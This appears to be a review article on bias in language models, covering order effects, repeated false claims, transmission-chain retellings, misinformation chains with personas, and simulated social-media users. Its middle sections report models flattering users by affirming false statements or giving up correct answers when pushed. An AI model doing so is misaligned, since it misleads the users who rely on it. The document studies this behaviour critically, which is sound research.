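| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

An agent's accuracy depends on how often it opens the counter-evidence and on how well it answers in each case:

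P(correct) = P(open) × P(correct | open) + P(not open) × P(correct | not open)

GPT-5.6 Sol never adopted the wrong suggestion after opening counter-evidence, so when it opened counter-evidence more often, its accuracy rose by almost the same amount. GLM-5 already opened counter-evidence in about three-quarters of trials, so its gain must have come mainly from using the documents better. MiniMax became less accurate even though it opened counter-evidence more often, and the experiment does not identify why. When the user made no suggestion, it still gave the wrong name in 23 percent of the trials where it opened counter-evidence, so it was already poor at resolving conflicts between documents.

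These exploratory trials on six models suggest that developers should find out where an agent fails before choosing an instruction, and should check its answers as well as the number of documents it opens.

### Small worlds, model judges and missing answers

The documents in these worlds had a median length of 17 or 18 words, and the snippets often revealed part of the evidence. Real sources are longer, repeat one another and vary in reliability. The experiments can show that changing the starting conditions affects an agent's search, but the effect could be quite different in size on the open web.

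Language models graded the answers, and a second model settled disputed cases. On 330 test answers with known grades, every judge scored at least 96.7 percent. A separate rule counted an answer as adopting the wrong name if the judge marked it incorrect and that name appeared anywhere in it. A check of 155 answers, many chosen because they looked doubtful, found 20 that this rule had miscounted. Removing them lowered Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points, so these errors do not explain the result.

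Missing answers are a more serious problem for Fable 5, which often returned empty responses. In the order experiment, the effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been. In the confirmation experiment, Fable 5 gave usable answers in 137 of 200 trials without a suggestion and 169 of 200 with a wrong one, so the effect could be anywhere from −30 to 17 points. Xiao and Yu drew no conclusion about the model.

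### When the user's message is biased

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether a biased message from a user makes a model more biased in its next decision. They took nine biases from the battery by Malberg and colleagues and tested every pairing of a bias in the user's message with a bias in the model's decision. Eight models, most from 2024, each received 300 cases per pairing, for a total of 24,300 cases per model.

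Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral one and after a biased one. If |m₀|, |mₙ| and |m_b| are the sizes of the bias scores in these conditions, ignoring direction, then

|m_b| − |m₀| = (|mₙ| − |m₀|) + (|m_b| − |mₙ|)

The first bracket is the effect of any earlier message, and the second is the effect of its biased content. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. The neutral message raised the score by 0.086, and the biased content then lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have measured only the net rise of 0.051 and probably attributed it to the user's bias.

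The net effect was a rise of 0.022 to 0.051 in six models, no change in GPT-4o and a fall of 0.064 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, was no more likely to increase that bias than other biases. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, rose consistently across the models.

The scores ignore direction, so messages that only made the models' answers less consistent could also raise the scores, as random answers did in the original battery. The paper also describes its scoring in two incompatible ways, once as a formula comparing two numerical answers and once as a key that assigns 0, 0.5 or 1 to a single choice. Until the researchers resolve this, the small differences between models deserve little weight.

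### Repeating a false statement

A user can also keep pressing the same false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* study of this by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to less obvious ones such as "Coffee stunts your growth", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. Seven models each gave 5,000 answers, which annotators classified without knowing which model had written them.

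Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false statement in only four answers (0.08 percent), while ChatGPT 3.5 did so in 12.3 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1 percent, and the other four models stayed below 1.5 percent. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed more statements as the conversation went on, from three of the 100 at first to 18 by the fiftieth repetition, sometimes switching back and forth. Conversations of the same length without the repeated claim would show how much of this drift came from repetition. The annotators also counted an answer as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood, so not every counted error was agreement with the user.

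The second experiment in ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) used 33 increasingly forceful messages, from mild disagreement to insults. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2 percent of its answers, but many of its replies were sarcastic, and the annotators agreed less about its answers than about any other model's. In the third experiment, models saw their own earlier errors in a new conversation. Four models corrected all their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, but four errors are too few to say much about its ability to correct itself.

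These experiments test whether models resist an insistent user, whereas the simulated news feeds in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) test for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly. The seven models are also old, but a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London suggests that the weakness is still common. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 models in one of the report's experiments gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when the researchers pushed back, most of them at the first objection. The report names only two of the 15 and gives no separate results for individual models, so its results don't show whether newer models resist better.

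## How messages change as models pass them on

A message changes as models summarise and rewrite each other's text, unlike when a user repeats the same false statement to a chatbot and only the model's answer can change. One model might condense a news report, a second might rewrite the summary for another audience, and a reader might see only the last version. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant retells what the previous one wrote, as in the game of telephone.

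### Retelling experiments with people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized the method in 1932. His English participants retold "The War of the Ghosts", a story with mythological elements from an unfamiliar culture. Their versions became shorter and easier for an English reader to follow. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the story had reached a conventional form, later participants changed it little.

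Later experiments compared different kinds of content in the same story. People passed on negative events more often than positive ones, and details about relationships more often than details about the weather. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that in chains of three people, retellings preserved a story's level of surprise even when they lost its facts.

A chain of retellings can make a slight preference easy to see. Suppose each retelling keeps 90 percent of the threatening details in a text and 80 percent of the others. After ten retellings, 35 percent of the threatening details and 11 percent of the others remain, so a threatening detail is more than three times as likely to survive. This calculation assumes that every retelling loses the same share of each kind of detail, and experiments with language models often contradict that assumption.

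### The first chains with a language model

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the texts from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to shorten a story, omitting information if necessary, then repeated the request on each result, for three rounds in total. They ran five of these chains per experiment and counted which details survived. They preregistered their predictions and analysis.

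| Content expected to survive | Example | Example of other content | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | She goes out for drinks with friends first | 5.8 |
| Negative | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | She moves to business class | 11.7 |
| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32.1 |
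| Threatening | A running shoe's strap can sprain an ankle | Its fabric may smell | 52.3 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | The hairs of a character's chin become spiders | Other details of an invented myth | 7.6 |

The last column shows how much larger a share of the expected content survived than of the other content, averaged over the chain. All five differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. ChatGPT also mostly retold ambiguous details as negative, as people had. In the story about the passenger, for example, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it.

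ChatGPT's results did not exactly match people's. ChatGPT kept more gossip than other social information, while people had retained both equally well. ChatGPT also kept more of the details that fitted stereotypes from the first summary onward, whereas people had at first kept more of those that contradicted stereotypes and only shifted later in the chain.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's preferences to its training text, which people wrote and preserved according to their own preferences. The experiments did not vary the training text, so they can't confirm this. The first three experiments each used a single story, and some details may have survived because they mattered to the plot. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a user who asks for only one summary would still get most of the effect.

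### The same stories retold by people and by ChatGPT

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's retellings with people's. They gave ChatGPT 116 short stories that 348 people had already retold in chains of three, along with the same instructions. In one story, a lonely man whose wife is often away tries to talk politics with his neighbours, but they get away from him by saying they have work to do.

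| Retelling | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| First | The neighbours listen kindly but decline to talk because of work | The man is ill and needs his wife, who is caring for a grandson |
| Second | The same events in slightly fewer words | The wife tries to see both, but prefers the grandson, who is now ill, because she and her husband argue about politics |
| Third | The same events, reworded | The wife cares for both, but she and her husband fight over politics, so she prefers the grandson |

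ChatGPT made one subtle mistake, presenting the neighbours' excuse as a real reason, and repeated it in later retellings. The people retelling the story invented an illness and a marital quarrel. Across all the stories, 55 to 60 percent of the concepts in each human retelling were new, while ChatGPT shortened each story once and then mostly replaced words with synonyms. Both the people and ChatGPT kept the stories about as happy or sad as they had been.

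Part of the difference comes from the task. People read the story on one page and retold it from memory on the next, whereas ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. Still, a simulation that used such a model to represent people spreading a rumour would probably include too few invented details.

The wording of the prompt may also affect how accurately a chain passes on a message. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) passed messages along chains of 15 model agents and found that the agents were more accurate than people, but tended to lengthen messages where people shorten them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 under three sets of instructions to test how much the result depends on the prompt. One set left out every directive about accuracy.

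### How small biases compound over 50 retellings

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of 50 steps each. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and asked each model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and task. After each step, software scored the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

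They looked for attractors, values toward which texts move wherever they start. For each model and task, they fitted a line relating a text's final score to its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If a second chain of 50 steps changes scores in the same way as the first, and s is between −1 and 1, scores approach I/(1 − s) as chains are repeated. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. After 50 steps, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.66. After another 50, they reach 0.34 and 0.56, and both continue toward 0.5.

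The researchers found an attractor for every model, task and property. But the formula produces one whenever s is within that range, even if the pull is weak, so the differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Open-ended tasks had stronger attractors than rephrasing, which left positivity largely unchanged. The models also moved some properties in opposite directions. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

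Because these shifts are slow, testing only one step can be misleading. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who tested only single answers could choose the wrong model for a system in which models repeatedly rewrite each other's text.

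The result also helps explain why Acerbi and Stubbersfield saw so little change after the first step. Once a story is short, a request to shorten it leaves little to do, whereas a request to continue a text allows new changes every time. However, the four scores measure style and length, not whether the texts remained true.

### Which facts and doubts survive

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked individual facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They then had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass the article along 100 chains of 100 steps each, instructing it to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

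On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within three steps. The article shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the last version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost information.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains deleted information without replacing it, because the texts became shorter but stayed on the same topic. But a text could do both even if a number in it had changed. Deleting words can also make a statement false. In the article, a councilman who opposes the plan argues that the budget is likely to increase. If a model drops "likely", the text presents his forecast as certain, and if it also drops the councilman, the text presents one opponent's opinion as fact.

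In a second experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive, with starting scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. The model made the tentative texts more assertive and the assertive ones less so, and after 100 steps all scored close to 4.4.

The researchers also showed the first or last versions to about 200 people per experiment. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 42 percent for readers of the last version. But people found the last versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. The originals may have been easy to improve on, since the most extreme one presented its claims as "mathematical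 fact".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how the certainty of real scientific and medical sentences changes when models paraphrase them. In one case, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote it as the explanation. Most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

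This is more compatible with Ghafouri and Ferrara's result than it may seem, because Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences for containing an expression such as "suggests", and those sentences had more room to become certain than to become tentative. They used another model to measure the changes by comparing each pair of sentences. Human annotators agreed only weakly with each other, but the model matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did.

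People inflate certainty too. Belem and colleagues cite research in which media coverage made about 30 percent of scientific findings sound more certain. But those journalists were writing for the public, and neither of these 2026 studies had people pass the same texts along a chain, so the studies can't show whether models distort certainty more than people do.

### Twenty-one personas and 30 rewrites

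The experiments described so far used models without personas. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play 21 characters, including a left-wing and a right-wing individual, a young parent, a conservative religious leader, a medical expert and a sensationalist news agency. The texts were ten news articles of roughly 100 to 200 words each, on subjects such as crime, cancer and tennis.

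The first model in a chain rewrote the original article in character. Each later model rewrote the previous version without seeing the original, for a total of 30 rewrites. After each rewrite, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers call the auditor, read the new version and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it.

The misinformation index is the number of the auditor's ten answers that differ from the reference answers. It runs from 0 to 10. The misinformation propagation rate is the average index over the chain:

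rate = (index after rewrite 1 + … + index after rewrite 30) / 30

The researchers call a chain a "factual error" if its rate is up to 1, a "lie" if its rate is above 1 and up to 3, and "propaganda" if its rate is above 3. If a chain ends with three of the ten facts missing, its final index is 3, but its rate depends on when those facts disappeared.

| When the three facts disappear | Final index | Propagation rate | Tier |
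|---|---|---|---|
| All in rewrite 1 | 3 | 3.0 | Lie |
| One each in rewrites 6, 11 and 21 | 3 | 1.8 | Lie |
| All in rewrite 25 | 3 | 0.6 | Factual error |

The last reader could receive the same article in all three cases. The propagation rate is the average number of wrong or missing answers in a chain. Despite its name, it does not measure how fast misinformation spreads or how many people it reaches.

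In the first experiment, every model in a chain had the same persona, which gave 210 pairs of persona and article. In the second, the researchers built 21 chains with randomly mixed personas and ran each article through all of them.

| Type of chain | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persona | 47 | 97 | 66 |
| Mixed personas | 13 | 18 | 179 |

The young parent had the highest average rate, 5.48, and the religious leader and lifestyle influencer were also near the top. The neutral news agency, technology expert and investigative journalist had the lowest rates. In many of the worst chains, the index jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

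Maurya and colleagues conclude that mixed audiences can quickly turn small distortions into severe misinformation. A simpler explanation is that a model can't pass on a fact that an earlier one removed, and each persona has different reasons to remove things. Eight of the 21 personas averaged above 3 on their own, and a random chain of 30 would almost certainly include several of them. Mixed chains would then lose more facts even if deletion were the only way the personas affected each other.

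### What the misinformation index counts

The index counts missing facts and false ones the same way. The article on cancer includes a forecast of about 610,000 deaths in the United States in 2024. If one rewrite leaves out the number and another changes it to six million, the auditor should answer "no" both times when asked whether the forecast is about 610,000, and each "no" raises the index by one. A short, accurate summary that covers only six of the ten facts would have an index of 4. If every later rewrite kept those six facts, the chain would count as propaganda even though it contained no false statements.

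The ranking of the personas suggests that omission accounts for much of the result. The young parent was instructed to remove or play down anything unsuitable for children, which would include much of an article about murder and rape. A persona described as having a limited understanding of complex ideas, who might replace terms with mistaken ones, was among the most accurate by this measure. The sensationalist news agency, which was instructed to exaggerate, was also much more accurate than the young parent.

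These prompts limit what the results can show about people, because the models were following instructions to slant or omit information. Testing whether such personas behave like the people they describe requires a separate comparison with human data.

Some of the questions are also poor tests of accuracy. The reference answer to all ten questions about each article is "yes". One question is whether the fall in crime was due solely to law enforcement, which the article does not claim. Another is whether Donald Trump and Kamala Harris agree on the need for diversity in AI research, although the article attributes that view only to Harris. Several are about whether rumours or investigations might follow, which cannot be determined from any article.

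If the auditor's answers went directly into the index, as the paper's description implies, some articles would score above zero even if they were copied perfectly. The crime article scored above the lowest tier with every persona, including the neutral news agency. Publishing the index of each original article would show how much of the score came from the questions.

In some mixed chains, the index rose to 5 and later fell to 1 or 0. Each later model saw only the previous version, so it could not have copied the missing facts from the original. The models may have supplied these facts from general knowledge, or the auditor may have judged similar texts differently. Having the auditor check the same version several times would distinguish between these explanations.

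The researchers chose the boundaries between tiers. A chain with an average of 3.0 is labeled a "lie" and one with 3.1 "propaganda", though both words normally imply an intention to deceive, which the index does not measure. The researchers acknowledge that a graded measure would capture partial distortions better.

Finally, every model in these chains had to rewrite the article and pass it on, so the article always reached the thirtieth model, even if it had become dull or implausible. People on social media can ignore a story or share it unchanged, and most research on how false news spreads is about that choice.

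### Separating lost facts from false ones

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, classifies articles more precisely, by whether they omit a false claim, assert it, quote it in order to reject it, or report it as someone's view without settling whether it is true. Only articles that assert the claim endorse it, but all except those that omit it give the next writer its full content.

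Liu applied this to 12 factual claims, such as where a NASA briefing took place, in small simulated communities of writers. Each of four models ran its own community, where two writers produced articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material. From the third round, each community split into two branches. Writers in one branch also received the previous round's articles, while writers in the other received outside material of the same length instead.

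By the last round, the branch that reused its own output had seven more articles containing the full false claim than the comparison branch (7.29 percentage points), but eight fewer articles endorsing it (8.33 points). Whether reusing output appears to help or harm therefore depends on whether one counts endorsements or mentions. Each branch had 96 articles, and the effects varied between claims and models, so their size is uncertain.

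Liu then removed the specific false details from the reused articles and left everything else, including the correct account and the signs of disagreement. For the 12 claims, this hardly changed how often the next writers repeated the error, because they still received the same false claim from outside six times in every set of 12 items.

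## Comparing simulated social media users with real people

Each agent on a simulated social media platform can choose whether to share a post, unlike agents in a chain of rewriting. Researchers use these platforms to forecast how a false story might spread, or what a change to the news feed would do, without experimenting on real users. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people.

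### How a simulated platform works

Each user on a simulated platform is an agent whose persona usually includes age, gender and education, and sometimes political views. A network records who follows whom. In every round, a program selects posts for each agent's feed and puts them in the agent's prompt. The agent responds with an action, such as liking, commenting, sharing or doing nothing, and the program updates the platform before the next round. Older simulations used fixed rules instead of language models. They needed little computing power and were easy to inspect, but their users could not react to what a post said.

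Small errors in the agents' behaviour can change a forecast completely. If each share shows a story to k new people, and each of them shares it with probability p, one share leads on average to

R = k × p

further shares. With k = 20 and p = 0.04, R is 0.8, and the story dies out after an average of five shares. With p = 0.06, R is 1.2 and the story can keep growing. Agents that share just two percentage points more often than people could therefore turn a rumour that fails into one that takes off.

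This is why simulated users need human biases. The illusory truth effect, for example, may raise p as people see the rumour again. Agents without this bias would make the rumour look less dangerous than it is. The ideal bias score for an assistant is usually zero, but for a simulated person it is whatever real people score. If real people score 0.3, a simulated person who scores 0.6 is as far off as one who scores zero.

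### A simulated counterpart for each survey respondent

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) matched real and simulated people one to one, using three existing surveys about false or misleading claims.

| Survey | Place and year | People | One of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | United States, 2023 | 486 | Vaccinated people give off Bluetooth signals |
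| Climate change | United States, 2025 | 377 | One eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity |
| Pandemic politics | South Korea, 2020 | 708 | Buying masks at a pharmacy leaks personal data for use in election fraud |

The respondents said whether they believed each claim and whether they would share it. They also described their background, attitudes, media habits and personal network, such as how many people they talked to and how many of those people knew each other. The researchers turned these answers into a profile of each person and asked models to answer as that person would, with separate requests for belief and sharing. They used 13 set-ups, based on models such as GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3, some with written reasoning and some without.

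Averaged over the set-ups, the simulated answers correlated only weakly with those of the matching people. For belief, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.32. For sharing, they were 0.28 in the health survey, 0.15 in the climate survey and close to zero (0.02) in the Korean survey.

The models also exaggerated the link between believing a claim and sharing it. In the climate survey, 59 percent of people agreed with a meme attacking the Paris climate treaty, but only 24 percent said they were likely to share it. People also share things they don't believe, for example to entertain friends or express an identity. The next table compares this link in people and models, and shows how much of the variation in answers a statistical model could predict from the profiles.

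| Survey | Belief–sharing correlation: people | Belief–sharing correlation: models | Variation in belief explained: people | Variation in belief explained: models | Variation in sharing explained: people | Variation in sharing explained: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | .606 | .925 | 7% | 83% | 19% | 86% |
| Climate | .418 | .956 | 10% | 76% | 21% | 75% |
| Politics | .342 | .749 | 23% | 74% | 4% | 58% |

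Moving the network information to the end of the profile, or replacing detailed answers with summary scores, changed the models' correlations by less than 0.03.

Some of the gap between people and models comes from the method. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers from the 13 set-ups before calculating these figures, which reduced random variation in the models' answers. The human answers were not averaged this way. If the profile explained half the variation in each set-up's answers and independent noise explained the rest, the profile would explain 1/(1 + 1/13), or 93 percent, of the variation in the average. Separate figures for each set-up would show how much of the gap remains without averaging.

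Averaging is a less likely explanation for the models' neglect of personal networks. To measure how much each group of features mattered, the researchers removed it from the statistical model and calculated

loss = 1 − (R² without the group / R² with all features)

where R² is the share of variation explained. If removing the network features lowered R² from 0.20 to 0.15, the loss would be a quarter. For real people, removing either the network features or the attitudes and behaviour caused a substantial loss. For the simulated people, removing the network features made little or no difference. The models relied too heavily on features such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use.

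The researchers looked for a source of this pattern in 42,583 pieces of the models' written reasoning, which often mentioned attitudes and seldom networks. They also searched the public training data of one model family, OLMo, and found 187 passages linking misinformation to a feature in the profiles. These passages often mentioned trust in science, social media use and health literacy. The models may therefore be repeating what people have written about misinformation, but Choi and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the pattern. Network information may also be harder to use, because a model has to combine facts about several people.

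Both distortions could mislead someone planning a campaign against misinformation. If simulated users share almost everything they believe and little else, a correction that changes beliefs will appear to reduce sharing more than it would among people. If they take little account of the people they talk to, the simulation may not capture the influence of friends, which is often the reason for simulating a network.

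### Repeated claims and familiar claims

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested whether simulated users show the illusory truth effect. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

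Familiarity can make people like something more or find it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A higher truth rating for the repeated statement would therefore not be enough to show a bias specific to truth. The researchers ran the experiment separately for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. A bias specific to truth would raise truth ratings more than the others, whereas a general response to familiarity would raise all four by similar amounts.

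They used 100 statements, ten sets of surrounding posts for each, three runs of every set and seven combinations of model and temperature, which produced 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
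| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen a mere exposure effect. Llama shows a small truth effect but otherwise rates repeated statements lower, and GPT-5-nano shows no truth effect and rates repeated statements as less interesting.

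These labels make the difference between Gemma and Qwen look clearer than it is. Qwen's truth ratings rose more than its interest and sentiment ratings, and only its importance ratings rose more. The two models might behave alike in a simulation of a rumour, since repetition raised both models' truth ratings by about one point. GPT-5-nano's resistance to repetition would help a fact-checking assistant, but would make it a poor stand-in for people who lack that resistance.

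The experiment compared statements seen five times with statements never seen, so it can't show whether repetition adds anything beyond a single exposure. The models could also comment on or share the posts, and a model that had endorsed a statement in the feed might later rate it as true to stay consistent. Because no people took part, the study can't show whether a rise of one point is close to the human effect.

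Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 6 percent for repetition, type of rating and model combined. Temperature made no detectable difference. The bias may not appear in every model, even within the same company. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found a truth effect without a general familiarity effect in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

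### Motivated reasoning with and without a persona

Motivated reasoning means processing information in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, such as the position of one's own party. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, which found that giving a model a persona can bias it in similar ways. But a model with a partisan persona may just be playing the role it was given. Pate and colleagues therefore ran their main tests without personas, to see whether the information that motivates people would have the same effect on models.

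The researchers ran ten models through four political experiments originally done with 8,558 people. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law. Some learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and their opinions moved toward their party's position. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which made no difference. The researchers gave the models the same information and checked whether the models' average opinions rose and fell across the conditions as people's had.

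The simulated users mostly did not reproduce the results from real people. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model gave too few usable answers for a comparison. Only three of the other 22 correlations with the human results were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

However, a model without a persona has no party, so it has little to defend when asked to justify its party affiliation. The result is better evidence about models used without personas than about those playing committed partisans. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic details in one experiment, and report that the results supported their main finding.

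### Setting an agent's bias to a chosen strength

A persona may also produce a bias of the wrong size. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) tested four models without a persona, with a persona from an earlier simulation (a helpful pharmacist named John Lin), and with the same persona but his job changed to economics professor. Earlier research had found that expertise in economics can weaken framing effects, so they expected the professor to be less susceptible than the pharmacist and to differ more from the model without a persona. Only GPT-4o mini met both expectations. In DeepSeek-V3, the professor was more susceptible than the pharmacist.

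The test differed slightly from the original disease problem. In the paper's example, 600 people are at risk, and one programme saves 200 while the other results in 400 deaths. These outcomes are the same and neither programme is a gamble, so the test measured which description a model chose, not whether the description made it more or less likely to choose a gamble.

The researchers then built CoBRA, a toolkit that works rather like a thermostat. The user chooses a strength for one of four biases. CoBRA measures the agent's current bias with questions based on classic experiments, adjusts the agent and measures again until it reaches the target. Each question has five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. The bias index is the average score, weighted by the probability of each answer:

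index = 4p₄ + 3p₃ + 2p₂ + 1p₁ + 0p₀

An agent that gives these answers with probabilities of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent, from most to least biased, has an index of 2.95.

CoBRA can adjust an agent by changing its prompt, for example by telling it to act with a bias of 40 percent. It can also alter the model's parameters through further training, or change its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. For the last method, the researchers compare the activations produced by prompts that encourage and discourage the bias. From the differences they calculate a direction v, and the simplest version of the method then changes each activation h to

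h′ = h + λv

where a larger λ gives a stronger bias.

In four open models, prompts could move the index by 2.57 points on average, the widest range of any method, but the index often jumped when the requested percentage changed slightly. Changing the activations gave smoother control over a range of about two points. Control was less reliable for confirmation bias, especially in a task that involved choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. When Liu and colleagues adjusted models using one experiment and tested them on another for the same bias, the models' answers differed less from each other than without CoBRA.

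To show how the toolkit could be used, the researchers simulated the spread of emotions on social media. Agents with a stronger bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow what others do, reacted more strongly to negative posts. This shows that the bandwagon setting affects the agents' behaviour in a new situation. The result is not independent evidence about people, because the researchers had decided how easily the agents would be influenced.

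To forecast real behaviour, a researcher would first have to measure the bias in people with the same questions and choose the setting that matches. Even then, an agent that matched people on a questionnaire might not behave like them when scrolling through a feed.

### Trying out changes to a news feed

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated version of Twitter/X to compare ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. The main analysis covered 13,835 agents, all played by GPT-4o-mini, with ages, genders and education levels drawn from real population data. In each of 20 rounds, an agent saw 40 real posts and could like, comment on or repost them, or follow their authors.

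The control group saw an ordinary feed. For the other groups, the researchers replaced two or four posts with posts from reliable news outlets. One group saw two news posts under the names of celebrities, and another saw two as the first and third posts in the feed.

| Feed | News engagements per round | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | 0.23 | 7.6% |
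| Two news posts under celebrity names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Every change increased engagement with news, and moving news up the feed had by far the largest effect. The personas had much less effect. Adding two news posts increased engagement about eightfold, while the largest difference between education groups was about 20 percent.

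The researchers could compare only the added posts with a human experiment. In a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, a change to YouTube recommendations showed people more news. The two studies differed in platform and in what they measured, so Li and colleagues calculated how much engagement rose for each extra unit of exposure:

efficiency = rise in news share of engagement / rise in news share of feed

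On YouTube, the share of recommendations that were news rose by 11.99 percentage points, and news's share of viewing rose by 16.29 points. Efficiency, the rise in viewing share divided by the rise in recommendation share, was therefore 1.36. In the simulation, efficiency was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

The first figure is very close to the human one, but the match doesn't show that the simulated agents chose news for human reasons. An agent that chose posts at random would have an efficiency of 1, because news would make up the same share of its engagement as of its feed. The simulated agents were therefore not far from random choice.

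No comparable human experiment exists for the celebrity names or for moving news up the feed. The effect of moving news up may largely reflect how language models process text. In the control group, 70 percent of engagement went to the first three posts, and a post in first place got the same engagement whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, but they scroll through a feed, while the model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. Showing the model the posts in an order that differs from their platform rank would help separate the effect of prompt order from the effect of rank.

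### How much the model and the format matter

Li and colleagues used one model for every agent. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) mixed several models in one network and swapped which model played which persona. The study shows how much a simulation can depend on the choice of model, but it does not compare models with people, because the personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

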